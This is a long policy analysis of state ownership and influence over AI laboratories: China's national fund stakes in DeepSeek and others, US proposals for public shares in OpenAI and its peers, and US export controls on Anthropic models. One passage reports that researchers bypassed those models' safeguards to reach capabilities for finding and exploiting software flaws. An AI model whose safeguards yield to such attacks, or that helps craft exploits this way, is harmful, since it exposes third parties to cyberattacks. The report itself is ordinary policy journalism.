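The first DeepSeek figure combines two public records. The company registry shows the fund with 0.28 per cent, as 东方财富网's *DeepSeek首轮融资落地 腾讯、宁德时代、国家人工智能产业基金悉数入股* (2026) reported. The valuation comes from a luggage maker, Anhui Korrun, which told the stock exchange that a fund it had invested in paid 2.9 billion yuan for an indirect 0.8265 per cent of DeepSeek. AsiaOne's *Chinese filing implies DeepSeek valuation of around $67b* (2026) derives a valuation of 350.88 billion yuan (the $67 billion in the headline is in Singapore dollars). The two figures fit the reported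 price:

980 million ÷ 350 billion ≈ 0.28%

Kuaishou disclosed the Kling purchase to the Hong Kong exchange, and 每日经济新闻's *快手：国家人工智能基金向北京可灵注入现金资本14亿元* (2026) summarises the notice. The evidence on Moonshot is weaker. 민 (2026), in *‘키미 K3 흥행’ 중국 문샷AI, 투자금 5조원 끌어모았다*, cites Bloomberg for a $3.5 billion funding round at a $35 billion valuation and says the fund was reportedly one of the main investors.

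The known purchases add up to about 3.4 billion yuan, less than 6 per cent of the fund's capital.

### What a quarter of a per cent can do

In DeepSeek's first funding round, private investors had to put their money into a partnership run by the founder, Liang Wenfeng, with no votes and no right to sell for five years, according to The Standard's *China's DeepSeek closes over US$7 billion funding with unusual deal structure*. Only the national fund bought shares in DeepSeek itself, with votes and no lock-up. The account comes from The Information, an American technology publication, and Reuters could not verify it at the time. The registry has since listed the fund as a direct shareholder alongside the partnership, which confirms part of the account.

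CIW's *DeepSeek gave Beijing the only outside vote* overstates what Beijing's shares can do when it concludes that a company dealing with DeepSeek is in effect dealing with Liang and Beijing. CIW itself puts Liang's control at about 84 per cent, and a fund with 0.28 per cent can't block anything he wants. CIW also writes that Beijing got the only outside "seat", but the reports it relies on mention votes, not a place on the board.

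The fund may gain more from information than from its votes. Under Chinese company law, any direct shareholder in a limited company, however small, can read the minutes of shareholders' meetings and the financial reports, and can ask to inspect the accounting books. Investors in Liang's partnership do not have these rights against DeepSeek. *DeepSeek，千亿融资落地* (杨, 2026) reports that those in the second round received little material about the company and asked for better terms without success. The fund's advantage may not last, because DeepSeek is preparing to list in Shanghai, and a shareholder in a joint-stock company normally needs a 3 per cent stake to inspect the books.

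The second round brought in far more state money. The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding* describes powerful state-backed institutions among the investors, and 智东西's *刚刚，梁文锋千亿融资细节曝光* (2026) relays the details. State investors, including China Mobile, China Telecom and the insurer China Life, supplied about 27 per cent of the 105.5 billion yuan raised, compared with 2 per cent of the first round. Their contribution bought about 4.6 per cent of DeepSeek at the new valuation of 615.5 billion yuan, reported in 世界新聞網's *DeepSeek2輪融資新增31股東 新估值超6000億 再刷新中國AI業紀錄*.

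Most of the state investment in DeepSeek came without votes. China Mobile's investment arm holds 7.65 per cent of the new investors' partnership, which in turn holds 17.27 per cent of DeepSeek, so its indirect interest is about 1.3 per cent. That is more than three times the national fund's interest, but a company that Liang controls holds the partnership's votes. One state investor stayed out because its own rules barred it from such a structure.

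The national fund again seems to have invested outside the partnership. DeepSeek's registered capital, the nominal sum used to calculate each investor's share, rose by about 3.47 million yuan, of which the partnership contributed 3.44 million. The remainder is about 0.16 per cent of the new total, the same share that 1 billion yuan would buy at the new valuation. If the fund acquired that share, it now holds about 0.39 per cent in total.

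None of this gives the state control over DeepSeek's processors. Although China and the United States together have most of the world's AI computing power, American export limits make the best chips very expensive in China. 智东西 reports that a server with eight Nvidia B300 processors went from about 15 million to 19 million yuan while the second round was under way. At the higher price, the fund's billion would pay for

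1,000 million ÷ 19 million × 8 ≈ 420 processors

The whole round would pay for about 44,000, if DeepSeek bought nothing else.

At Kling the fund looks much more like an ordinary investor. It has the right to have its shares bought back, but so does Charoen Pokphand Robot, a foreign company that joined on the same day. CIW's *Kling AI hits RMB850M as Kuaishou secures RMB19B round* lists smaller stakes for Alibaba (0.87 per cent), Tencent (0.44 per cent) and Baidu (0.22 per cent). Kuaishou kept 52.45 per cent of the votes when the round closed in October, according to The Standard's *Kuaishou's Kling AI unit completes a near 20 billion yuan funding round*.

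### Zhipu and the cities

Cities bought stakes in laboratories before the national fund did. Zhipu, which grew out of a research group at Tsinghua University in Beijing, raised about 1.8 billion yuan in March 2025 from investment companies belonging to Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu. Two Shanghai state investors promised another 1 billion yuan that July. Cities usually want something local in return, such as an office, a data centre or a model for nearby industry, so a laboratory backed by four cities may have to meet separate expectations from each.

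Zhipu listed in Hong Kong in January 2026 as Knowledge Atlas Technology. Its prospectus identifies a group around the founders, with about a third of the votes, as the controlling shareholders, and lists the city funds among the minority investors. Since the listing, outsiders can learn more about Zhipu's finances than about DeepSeek's, but they may not learn when a city sells its shares, because Hong Kong requires only shareholders with at least 5 per cent to report their dealings.

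Zhipu also invests alongside one of these cities. QuantGroup (2026) announced a venture fund of 1 billion yuan. Two partners backed by local government in Hangzhou hold 60 per cent of it, and a Zhipu affiliate is a smaller partner. When a city owns part of a laboratory and also invests with it elsewhere, a list of the laboratory's shareholders may not show the city's full financial interest in its success.

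### Direction without ownership

The state sometimes takes a special management share, often called a golden share. In April 2021 a company owned by three state bodies, one of them a fund set up by the internet regulator, bought 1 per cent of the main Chinese subsidiary of ByteDance, which owns TikTok and develops the Doubao models. The purchase gave the company the right to appoint one of the subsidiary's three directors, which a 1 per cent stake would not normally allow. The national fund's agreement with DeepSeek is not public and could contain a similar right.

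The Communist Party can form committees in companies where the state owns no shares. Its constitution calls for a party organisation wherever at least three members work, and company law requires firms to accommodate the organisation's activities. Many such committees do little more than hold meetings, but they can matter in a crisis. When regulators closed a ByteDance joke app in April 2018, the company's founder, Zhang Yiming, published an apology in which he promised to strengthen the party's work in the company and increase the number of content reviewers from 6,000 to 10,000.

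Compulsory filing gives the state its most direct influence over releases. Since August 2023, companies have had to pass a security assessment and file with the internet regulator if they offer the public in mainland China a generative AI service capable of influencing opinion. Baidu, Zhipu and the Shanghai AI Laboratory were among the first to pass, that same month. A technical standard from February 2024 lists 31 risks, starting with content that violates "core socialist values". The model must refuse at least 95 per cent of the test questions it should refuse, and no more than 5 per cent of those it should answer.

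A Chinese regulator can therefore keep a chatbot off the market, which the authorities in California and New York cannot do. But the assessment mainly concerns content, discrimination, privacy and commercial wrongdoing, so a model could pass it and still help a skilled user with a cyberattack. It applies to services offered to the public in China, so a laboratory that only publishes weights for developers abroad may fall outside it.

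The state can also restrict the movement of people and technology. The Information reported in March 2025 that some DeepSeek employees could not travel abroad freely and that the laboratory's parent, the hedge fund High-Flyer, was holding their passports. In August 2020, while the American government was trying to force TikTok's sale, China's commerce and science ministries began requiring a licence to export recommendation algorithms like TikTok's. Beijing could then veto the sale of the algorithm without owning any part of TikTok. A similar rule for model weights would end open releases much faster than a shareholder vote could.

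### The public institutes

The Chinese state has also founded laboratories itself. The science ministry and the Beijing city government backed the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a non-profit that opened in 2018 with support from universities and technology companies. In 2021 it presented Wu Dao 2.0, a model with 1.75 trillion parameters, when few Chinese companies were attempting anything as large. Companies have since taken over most frontier work, and BAAI has become better known for research tools and smaller open models. It also co-organised a meeting in Beijing in March 2024 at which Chinese and Western scientists proposed red lines for AI, including a ban on systems that copy or improve themselves without human approval.

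The Shanghai AI Laboratory, which opened in 2020 with the city's support, makes the open-weight InternLM models and has also published on frontier risk. In July 2025 it released a risk management framework with Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy. The framework sets "yellow lines", or early warnings, and "red lines", which no model should cross. A companion report, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), assessed recent models against these lines in seven areas, including cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, deception and self-replication.

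None of the tested models crossed a red line. Most crossed the yellow line for persuasion, and the testers could not rule out the same for biological and chemical risks. These models are now well behind the best, so the findings are weak evidence about Kimi K3. The method is still useful because it gives Chinese developers a published set of tests in their own language.

Private laboratories are under no obligation to use it. METR's December 2025 list of twelve published safety frameworks included none from a Chinese company, although Zhipu had made the same promise in Seoul as Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute. The most detailed public work on frontier risk in China thus comes from a state-founded institute that is not building the country's strongest models. This division is sensible as long as the institute can test other laboratories' models. It can test models with open weights,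 but only after they are published, when a warning can no longer stop the release.

### Does state money close the models?

The national fund's companies have not stopped publishing weights so far, which is some evidence that state money does not make laboratories secretive. *China's Moonshot AI passes funding goal to hit $45.2 billion valuation* (2026) reports that Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3 on 27 July, just as the round with the fund closed. The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time* reports that Liang told prospective investors DeepSeek would keep building open-source models. Kling's models are closed, but Kuaishou had been running them as a paid service for two years before the fund invested.

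A few months is too short a time to settle the matter. Moonshot had probably decided on K3's release before it signed with its new investors, and both DeepSeek and Moonshot have commercial reasons to publish their models' weights. Open weights attract users abroad who would hesitate to send data to a Chinese server, and they let other companies supply the processors to run the models. These reasons could weaken once the two laboratories have public shareholders who want revenue.

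The laboratories are also only partly open. Unlike the Apertus team, neither publishes its training data, and DeepSeek shares little information even with its own investors. Their openness will be better tested when a Chinese laboratory has a model that officials consider too useful to release openly.

### Does it pick winners?

The state backs several companies that compete with one another, so it probably does not want a single national champion. The national fund has shares in DeepSeek and, according to Bloomberg, Moonshot. China Mobile invested in both, and joined an earlier Moonshot round described in *China's Moonshot AI Raises $2 Billion at $20 Billion Valuation*. Zhipu has investment from its city's funds, and Shanghai's state fund of funds counts MiniMax among its successes, according to Wang (2026) in *Shanghai's FoF Gets New Investment With 17 Sub-Funds*.

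The timing also suggests that the national fund follows the market. It bought into DeepSeek more than a year after the laboratory became famous, and into Moonshot in the month K3 came out. It supplied about 2% of the money in DeepSeek's first round, and Liang would easily have found another investor for that amount. Beijing's earlier attempt to choose leading companies was less successful. The four companies that the science ministry named in 2017 to lead national AI platforms did not include DeepSeek, Moonshot or Zhipu, none of which existed yet.

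In *Why China's AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy*, Leia Wang sees China's crowded AI market as a deliberate state strategy. In her account, the state floods a priority sector with capital, as it did with solar panels and electric cars, and lets competition determine which companies survive, accepting that many will fail. She cites roughly 80,000 Chinese AI companies that dissolved or deregistered in two years.

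The claim is more persuasive for the late stages. By Wang's figures, foreign investors' share of Chinese venture deals fell from 54.8 per cent in 2018 to about 20 per cent in 2023, so a company that state investors avoid has fewer alternatives than before. An investment by the national fund may also reassure banks and ministries that the state favours a laboratory. That reassurance would help DeepSeek against a small competitor far more than the billion yuan would, but it is too soon after the purchases to tell whether this happens.

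### Foreign bans

Several governments restricted DeepSeek long before the Chinese state owned any of it. Taiwan told public bodies not to use DeepSeek's products in January 2025, and Australia removed them from government devices a few days later, both on security grounds. The Czech government banned them from public administration that July, saying that a Chinese company must cooperate with the Chinese authorities, who could therefore obtain data held on its servers. That argument applies equally to a company with no state shareholder, so the fund's purchase does little to strengthen it.

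American restrictions have gone further with laboratories that have closer state ties. The Commerce Department put Zhipu on its export blacklist in January 2025 and BAAI in March, citing Chinese military modernisation in Zhipu's case. The listings limit the American technology they can buy, but do not forbid Americans from using their models.

Open weights complicate bans based on data access, because users can run the models without sending data to the developer. The Czech cybersecurity agency's ban covers DeepSeek's app but exempts its open models if users run them on their own machines with no connection to the company's servers. The exemption addresses espionage through the servers, but a local copy will still refuse any political questions DeepSeek trained it to refuse, unless the user retrains it.

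## Proposals for public shares in American laboratories

Since January 2025 the United States government has also taken stakes in more than 40 private companies, most of them in chips, minerals or quantum computing, but not yet in a leading AI laboratory. OpenAI has reportedly offered the government shares, Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont wants it to own half of every large AI company, and President Trump has talked about the government buying stakes in the laboratories and Nvidia. By early December 2026 no agreement with a laboratory had become public, and Congress had passed no law to bring one about.

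### The Intel purchase

The largest purchase by far was of shares in Intel, a struggling American chipmaker. In August 2025 the government agreed to buy 433.3 million shares at $20.47 each, or $8.9 billion for 9.9 per cent of the company, as Mancini reports in *Trump Says He ‘Would Have Loved’ an Nvidia Stake*. According to IBTimes UK's *Trump Floats US Government Stake in NVIDIA* (2026), the money came from two existing programmes, with $5.7 billion from unpaid grants under the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law that subsidises American chip factories, and $3.2 billion from Secure Enclave, a programme for military chips. Thubron (2026), in *US government could take a stake in OpenAI*, gives a total of $11.1 billion, which apparently includes grants that Intel had already received.

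The stake is passive. The government has no seat on Intel's board, and Intel said when it announced the deal that the government would vote with the board on most matters.

On paper the purchase has been very profitable. Mint reports that the shares were worth as much as $61 billion before a sell-off cut their value to about $41 billion. The deal also ended a dispute in which Trump had demanded that Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, resign over past ties to China. Days after that demand, according to CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*, Trump suggested the stake to Tan, who agreed and kept his job. Other companies in trouble with the White House could conclude that giving the government a stake might help them too.

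### OpenAI's offer

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, first raised the idea of a government stake with Trump in 2025. In April 2026 OpenAI published a paper proposing a Public Wealth Fund that would give every citizen, including people with no investments, a share in the growth AI produces. The fund could hold a diversified mix of AI companies and other firms that use the technology, according to a passage Thubron quotes from the paper. OpenAI left policymakers and the companies to decide who would pay into the fund.

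By June, senior officials were discussing a more specific plan with the companies. The companies would voluntarily hand over shares, and the returns might pay for a dividend to American households. Trump told reporters that the public could receive "pieces" of AI companies.

The 5 per cent figure comes from a Financial Times report of 2 July. According to that report, as relayed by Ziady (2026) in *OpenAI in talks to give Trump administration a 5% stake*, OpenAI's executives had suggested that each leading American developer put 5 per cent of its shares into a vehicle like the Alaska Permanent Fund. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* lists the other developers as Google, Anthropic, xAI and Meta. Altman had discussed the plan with Trump, two cabinet secretaries and Sanders, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Reportedly Floats Giving 5% Stake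 To Government Amid IPO Race*. It was unclear whether any of the other companies would agree.

Alaska's fund is an imperfect model for one that would hold 5 per cent of five technology companies. Alaska invests the state's oil money in a broad range of assets and pays residents a yearly dividend, so the payments don't depend on how the oil companies' shares perform. The technology fund would depend almost entirely on the shares of those five companies. OpenAI's April version was closer to Alaska's fund.

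### The Sanders bill

Sanders had also discussed a fund with Altman, but he wants a stake ten times as large and would make it compulsory. His draft bill, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, is on the U.S. Senate's website with the sponsor, bill number and date left blank.

The draft covers far more than laboratories. It applies to any company with annual revenue of more than $200 million from AI data centres, AI computing hardware, advanced robotics or "AI services". "AI services" means developing, distributing or selling a model trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, which is the European threshold for systemic risk and a tenth of the Californian threshold. The draft would cover Nvidia as a hardware maker, as well as many companies that only run data centres.

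Each company would pay a tax in newly issued shares, enough to give the Treasury 50 per cent of the company. If a company has N shares and the government is to own a fraction s of the enlarged total, the number of new shares is

n = N × s / (1 − s)

Issuing new shares to create a 50 per cent public stake would double the company's share count, so an investor who owned 20 per cent would be left with 10 per cent. If the 5 per cent plan also used new shares, the share count would rise by about 5.3 per cent and the same investor would keep 19 per cent.

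The Treasury would receive half of every class of share. At Anthropic, the founders and the Long-Term Benefit Trust each get their power from a single special share. Read literally, the proposal would require Anthropic to issue a second share of both special classes, and the founders and the trust would each have to share their powers with the government.

After the tax first applied, a company would owe the government one new share for every share it issued to investors or employees, so The Decoder's *OpenAI and the Trump administration are negotiating a government stake* is not quite right to describe the tax as one-time. This requirement would strongly discourage companies from selling shares to raise money. Suppose that OpenAI, already half owned by the government and worth $1.25 trillion, raises $20 billion from investors who pay a fair price. The company is then worth $1.27 trillion,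 and the government owns half, or $635 billion. The new investors own $20 billion of the other half, which leaves $615 billion for the earlier private owners, who had $625 billion before. They would lose 50 cents for every dollar the company raised. A laboratory in this position would borrow as much as it could instead, or go without the processors it had wanted to buy.

Companies with other businesses would have 90 days to separate them from their AI work, and the tax would then apply only to the AI company. Google would have to split off its laboratory, and SpaceX would have to split off xAI. No owner of the separated company could engage in any other business, so Amazon and Google would probably have to sell their stakes in Anthropic as well. Ninety days is a very short time for transactions of this size.

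### Who would vote the shares

An Independent Commission for Democratic AI, inside the Treasury, would manage the fund and vote its shares. The president would appoint the seven commissioners, with the Senate's consent, from lists submitted by the Senate majority leader and the Speaker of the House. No more than four could belong to one party. Commissioners could not own shares in the companies, have worked for one in the previous two years, or join one for five years after leaving the commission.

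The commission would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. It would appoint as many directors to each company's board as its votes allowed. These directors could pursue the five goals even against the company's financial interests, and shareholders could not sue them for it. With exactly half the votes, the commission could block a decision but could not pass one if every other shareholder voted against it. But since some shareholders never vote, the commission would usually win.

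The U.S. Senate draft forbids the commission from using its votes to coordinate companies that compete in the same market, and requires it to publish its votes every quarter. The draft also calls for an annual report on the actions of commissioners who serve on company boards, but another clause bars anyone on such a board from being a commissioner. The report would cover nobody if both clauses were applied literally, which looks like a drafting mistake.

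### What the public would receive

| | 5 per cent plan | Sanders draft |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI and Meta | Any company with over $200 million a year from AI business |
| Transfer of shares | Voluntary | Compulsory, as a tax |
| Voting | No published terms | Commission votes and appoints directors |
| Payments | Dividends on the Alaskan model | Up to 5 per cent of the fund's value a year, as Congress decides |

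Under the draft, Congress could spend the yearly 5 per cent on direct payments, health care, education, housing or the environment. If OpenAI is valued at $1.25 trillion, half of it would be worth $625 billion. Paying out 5 per cent of that would provide $31 billion a year, or about $92 for each of roughly 340 million Americans. A 5 per cent stake with the same payout rule would yield about $9 each. Shares in the other companies would increase both amounts, but Alaska's dividend was $1,000 in 2025, which was low by recent standards.

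Cash for payments to citizens would also be hard to find. OpenAI had an operating loss of about $13.5 billion in its latest quarter, according to Exame's *OpenAI enfrenta resistência para captar US$ 20 bilhões* (2026), so it is unlikely to pay dividends soon. Under the Sanders draft, no payment could require the fund to sell shares. The commission could still choose to sell some to pay citizens, but it would lose the votes that come with them.

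### Trump on the laboratories and Nvidia

In an interview with TIME on 28 September, published on 1 October, Trump ruled out nationalising the leading laboratories. When asked why the government did not take shares in them, as it had with Intel, he replied "I might" (Stan, 2026, *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*). Anthropic and the administration had both denied discussing a government stake in Anthropic.

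Trump was similarly vague about Nvidia. He told CNBC on 23 November that he would have loved a stake but did not want to get sued, and joked about an insider-trading case against the government. He added that it was probably not too late to take a stake. On 1 December, Semafor reported that he had raised the idea privately. According to The Business Times' *Trump administration weighs taking Nvidia stake*, White House officials wanted people to take the idea seriously, although Trump had not yet proposed it to Nvidia.

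Townhall's *Trump Pushes Federal Stake in Nvidia As Cabinet Official Warns Against It* (2026) presents Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as an opponent of the plan. Bessent said that Nvidia needs no financial support, but Mancini dates the remark to just after the Intel deal, so it is poor evidence of a current cabinet dispute.

A stake in Nvidia would be much harder to pay for than the one in Intel, because the government owes Nvidia no comparable grants that it could convert into shares. Nvidia's shares rose 31.5 per cent on the day of the CNBC interview, which added about $1 trillion to its value and implies a total of around $4 trillion. A 5 per cent stake would therefore cost about $200 billion, compared with the roughly $30 billion the government has spent on all its stakes so far.

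Trump also has a personal interest. Zeballos-Roig reports in *Trump cites his own Nvidia stock* that Trump owned at least $12 million of Nvidia shares, according to his June disclosure, and has not put his assets in a blind trust. The White House says independent managers make all the investment decisions.

### What a safety delay would cost the government

A government that owns shares in a laboratory loses money if it delays one of the laboratory's models and the share price falls. The loss is the size of the stake times the percentage fall times the company's value. OpenAI's funding round in March valued it at $852 billion. If a safety delay cut that by 1 per cent, a 5 per cent holder would lose

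0.05 × 0.01 × $852 billion = $426 million

OpenAI has since raised $11 billion at a higher valuation, $1.25 trillion, in the first part of a round that was still open at the start of December (Hindustan Times, *OpenAI completes $11 billion portion of funding at $1.25 trillion value*).

| OpenAI valuation | 5% stake | Loss on it from a 1% fall | 50% stake | Loss on it from a 1% fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
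| $852 billion (March) | $42.6 billion | $426 million | $426 billion | $4.26 billion |
| $1.25 trillion (November) | $62.5 billion | $625 million | $625 billion | $6.25 billion |

The Rio Times' *OpenAI Reportedly Raises US$11 Billion* (2026) cautions that the March valuation included the new money, while nobody has confirmed that the November one does. Any difference would be at most $20 billion and would change the second row by less than 2 per cent.

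Suppose that a month's delay would spare the public an expected $2 billion in harm. An official who weighed this against the loss on the government's shares would order the delay if the government held a 5 per cent stake but not if it held 50 per cent, even though the risk is the same in both cases.

The 1 per cent figure is only an illustration, and ordinary market movements can be much larger. OpenAI first sought a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion for its latest round. The reduction to $1.25 trillion would have cost a 5 per cent holder $7.5 billion, twelve times the loss in the example. The Treasury already has something like a stake, because it collects 21 per cent of corporate profits in tax. A 5 per cent holding would therefore add a real but modest temptation for a government with a budget in the trillions.

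The incentive to protect a laboratory's share price may be stronger for a politician. When Trump defended the idea of government stakes in laboratories, he cited the roughly $60 billion he said the government had made on Intel. A president who treats a share price as proof of his success will not welcome an official whose decisions lower it, even if the money matters little to the Treasury.

A fund that owned part of every laboratory would be less likely to favour one company than a fund with narrower holdings, but more likely to resist general regulation. If OpenAI's delay sent customers to its rivals, a $12.5 billion loss at OpenAI might come with a $10 billion gain at the others. A fund with 5 per cent of each would then lose only $125 million, so it would have little reason to protect OpenAI in particular. A strict rule for the whole industry would bring no offsetting gain.

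A shareholder can also gain from caution, because the shares could lose far more than 1 per cent if a rushed release led to a disaster. An administration that wants good figures before the next election might overlook this risk, which a patient owner would take into account.

### Why supporters want public ownership

Altman argues that a stake would let the public share in AI's financial gains. Sanders argues that the public is owed part of the proceeds because AI companies built their models on books, songs, code and conversations that belong to humanity in common, and took them without permission or payment. His argument would justify a return to the public even if AI companies had caused no harm. It does not justify the specific figure of 50 per cent, or requiring as much from a maker of networking equipment as from the developer that trained on the books.

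An ordinary tax could also raise money for the public. Shares have an advantage over a tax if the companies become very valuable before they report much profit, because the public would own part of that value from the start. Shares are a worse choice if the companies fail, although the government would not lose a purchase price on shares it had received for nothing.

Ziady makes a separate argument about legitimacy, suggesting that sharing the wealth could ease public hostility to a technology that threatens jobs. But $9 a year seems unlikely to reconcile anyone to losing a job, so the 5 per cent plan would have to pay far more to reduce that hostility much.

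The findings in Sanders's draft cite OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk as industry leaders who support a fund that gives Americans "a seat at the table" on safety. The evidence for this is weak, because the OpenAI quotation concerns only a share in growth and Musk's concerns federal cheques. Only Anthropic's proposal, for a fund that would "shape the sector's behavior" as well as distribute wealth, resembles what Sanders wants.

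### A referee with shares

Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, makes the best-known objection. He told CBS News that the government is supposed to be a neutral referee when it regulates companies or buys from them, and that it can't be one if it has a stake in some of the teams.

The usual reply is that the shares could carry no votes, or that the government could promise to stay passive, as it did at Intel. Either arrangement would protect the company from political interference, but the incentive in the worked example would remain, because the loss is $625 million with or without a vote. The government would also give up its say in the company's decisions, which for Sanders is half the purpose of owning the shares.

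Two other designs would do more to limit the government's financial interest in any one laboratory. The fund could gradually sell the shares it received and buy a broad mix of assets, as Alaska does with its oil money, until no single laboratory made up much of its holdings. Or the government could hold a "golden share" like the one in U.S. Steel, which lets it veto some of the company's decisions. A similar share in a laboratory could carry a veto over releases but no claim on profits, so the government would not lose money on it from a delay. It would not share in any gains either, so a country that wanted both control and profits would need two separate instruments.

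DeHaven also worries that the government will help companies it owns at the expense of their rivals. OpenAI's plan answers this in part by asking for the same 5 per cent from each leading developer. But if only OpenAI gave shares, its competitors would face a regulator that owned part of OpenAI. Even under the plan, a new company outside the original five would face a regulator that owned part of all of them. The contributions may also be less voluntary than described, since the administration was restricting the release of new models from both OpenAI and Anthropic in the weeks when it was discussing shares.

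### What the federal portfolio shows so far

The stakes the government already holds are the best available evidence on these arguments, but counts of them vary, probably because some deals have not closed and the counts use different definitions. CBS News cites a Cato count of 41 companies. Mint counts 43 deals, including warrants, which are rights to buy shares later, and Zeballos-Roig gives 49 stakes.

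The terms vary widely, as these examples from CBS News show.

| Company | What the government gave | What it received |
|---|---|---|
| Intel | Up to $8.9 billion | About 10 per cent of the shares |
| MP Materials (rare-earth magnets) | $400 million | Convertible preferred stock and a ten-year warrant |
| Lithium Americas | Deferred loan payments | Warrants for 5 per cent of the company |
| Trilogy Metals | $35.6 million | 10 per cent of the shares |

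Several departments negotiated these deals, and nobody manages the results as a whole. Jonathan Hillman of the Council on Foreign Relations told Mint that there are "many dealmakers and no chief investment officer". A fund with its own managers, like the one Sanders proposes, would improve on this.

Legal authority is a more serious weakness. Analysts cited by Mint consider the authority for many of the custom-made deals untested. CBS News notes that Congress authorised the 2008 bank rescues, whereas according to DeHaven the present administration has built its portfolio without legislation. For Intel, it could use money that Congress had set aside for chips, but no such fund exists for laboratories. A company might be able to donate shares, but under the Constitution the Treasury cannot pay citizens a dividend from them unless Congress appropriates the money.

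OpenAI's plan therefore seems to need an act of Congress to do what Altman promises. Ziady reports that it might need one, and Engadget reports that it would. Legislation would answer the objection about authority, but companies would surely challenge the Sanders version in court, arguing that a tax of half their shares is a seizure of property without compensation.

None of these accounts documents a case in which officials favoured a company because the government owned part of it. That is mildly reassuring, but most of the stakes are less than two years old, and outsiders know little about how officials handle them. House and Senate Democrats have requested documents on MP Materials, Lithium Americas and Trilogy Metals, and want to know whether the stakes have influenced permits or other regulatory decisions. Democrats won the midterm elections, and DeHaven expects the new Congress to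 investigate in 2027.

The most suggestive case is Intel, where Trump's hostility to the chief executive ended when the company gave up a tenth of its shares. This does not show that regulators have since been lenient with Intel, but a laboratory could reasonably hope that giving up 5 per cent would win the same goodwill. The Decoder similarly suggests that a close tie to the government before a stock-market listing could protect OpenAI from regulation.

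The same article compares the danger with the 2008 financial crisis. A government that owns shares in a failing laboratory has a reason to rescue it with public money. OpenAI has been inconsistent about whether it wants such help. In late 2025 its finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested government support but quickly withdrew the suggestion. Altman said that the market should deal with any failure, yet OpenAI also asked the White House for grants, loans and loan guarantees to expand industrial capacity.

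Sanders's draft forbids the fund from rescuing an insolvent company. The ban covers only the fund's own money, so another department could still provide a loan. Congress would find it very hard to refuse such a loan, because the fund would own half of every large AI company and pay for health care and housing.

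## American government control without ownership

In 2026 the American government owned no shares in Anthropic or OpenAI, but it used export law to make Anthropic withdraw its two newest models, used procurement law to shut Anthropic out of military contracts, and persuaded OpenAI to limit a launch simply by asking. It can also reward companies with help in foreign markets and access to public supercomputers.

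### Voluntary testing before release

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. It requires several departments to develop classified tests of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer may ask whether an unfinished model qualifies, give the government access to it for up to 30 days, and work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" that will get it early.

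The 30 days of government access come before the release to those partners. JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* (2026) puts them before the public release, which implies that officials get access later than they might. If the partners then had the model to themselves for a month, officials would first see it two months before the public did.

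A president can direct federal agencies by executive order, but needs a statute to impose new duties on private companies. The order accordingly states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises compulsory licensing or clearance. But that disclaimer covers only that section, and another clause preserves departments' existing powers under other laws.

*Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), by the law firm Ropes & Gray, describes the scheme as voluntary in form but as a substantial system of government review. TechTarget doubts that a company bidding for federal contracts would feel free to refuse. Representative Don Beyer, by contrast, complains that companies can still release powerful models as they like. Both criticisms can be right, because the pressure falls mainly on developers that want federal business.

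The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, gives 1 August as the deadline for the tests and the voluntary framework. It warns that developers may decline to take part, that the review may be too short to find the risks, and that federal systems holding sensitive model details would attract attackers. The order came with no new funding. Its tests cover only cyber capabilities, so a model that was poor at hacking but good at designing pathogens would not be covered. The order does not require the NSA to publish its threshold, the models it designates or the results.

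### The June letter to Anthropic

Ten days later, on 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed a letter under one of his department's existing powers. It required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting Claude Mythos 5 or Claude Fable 5. Export law can treat giving technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, so the letter also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, and it switched both models off for everybody.

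The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) traces the letter to a warning from another American company. Researchers had reportedly bypassed the models' safeguards and gained access to capabilities such as finding unknown software flaws and writing code to exploit them. RedState's *Trump Administration Slaps Export Controls on Anthropic's Two Newest AI Models* (2026) reports that an unnamed official told Axios the administration had already pressed Anthropic to pause the release and that Anthropic had declined.

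Lutnick relied on two legal provisions. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The export regulations also let the department tell a company that it needs a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that a product will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China or Russia.

The government did not publish the letter, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* noted. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) said the letter gave no specific details of the national security concern. A few days later, Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reported that Lutnick had cited the danger of military intelligence users in China, Russia or elsewhere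 getting the models. The two accounts are compatible, since Anthropic apparently knew what kind of harm officials feared but lacked the evidence to fix the problem or dispute it.

Mayer Brown accepts that the fear had a factual basis, given what the models could reportedly do, but considers the legal reasoning new in two ways. The department had never treated an AI model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology, or remote use of a model as an export. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 its export office, the Bureau of Industry and Security, had advised companies that using software over the internet is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. A bill before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give the bureau power over remote access, which suggests that its sponsors think the bureau lacks that power now.

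Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to, according to S&P Global (2026). That is surprising because the measure is based on the intentions of foreign intelligence services, and the Commerce Department is not the government's main source of expertise on that subject.

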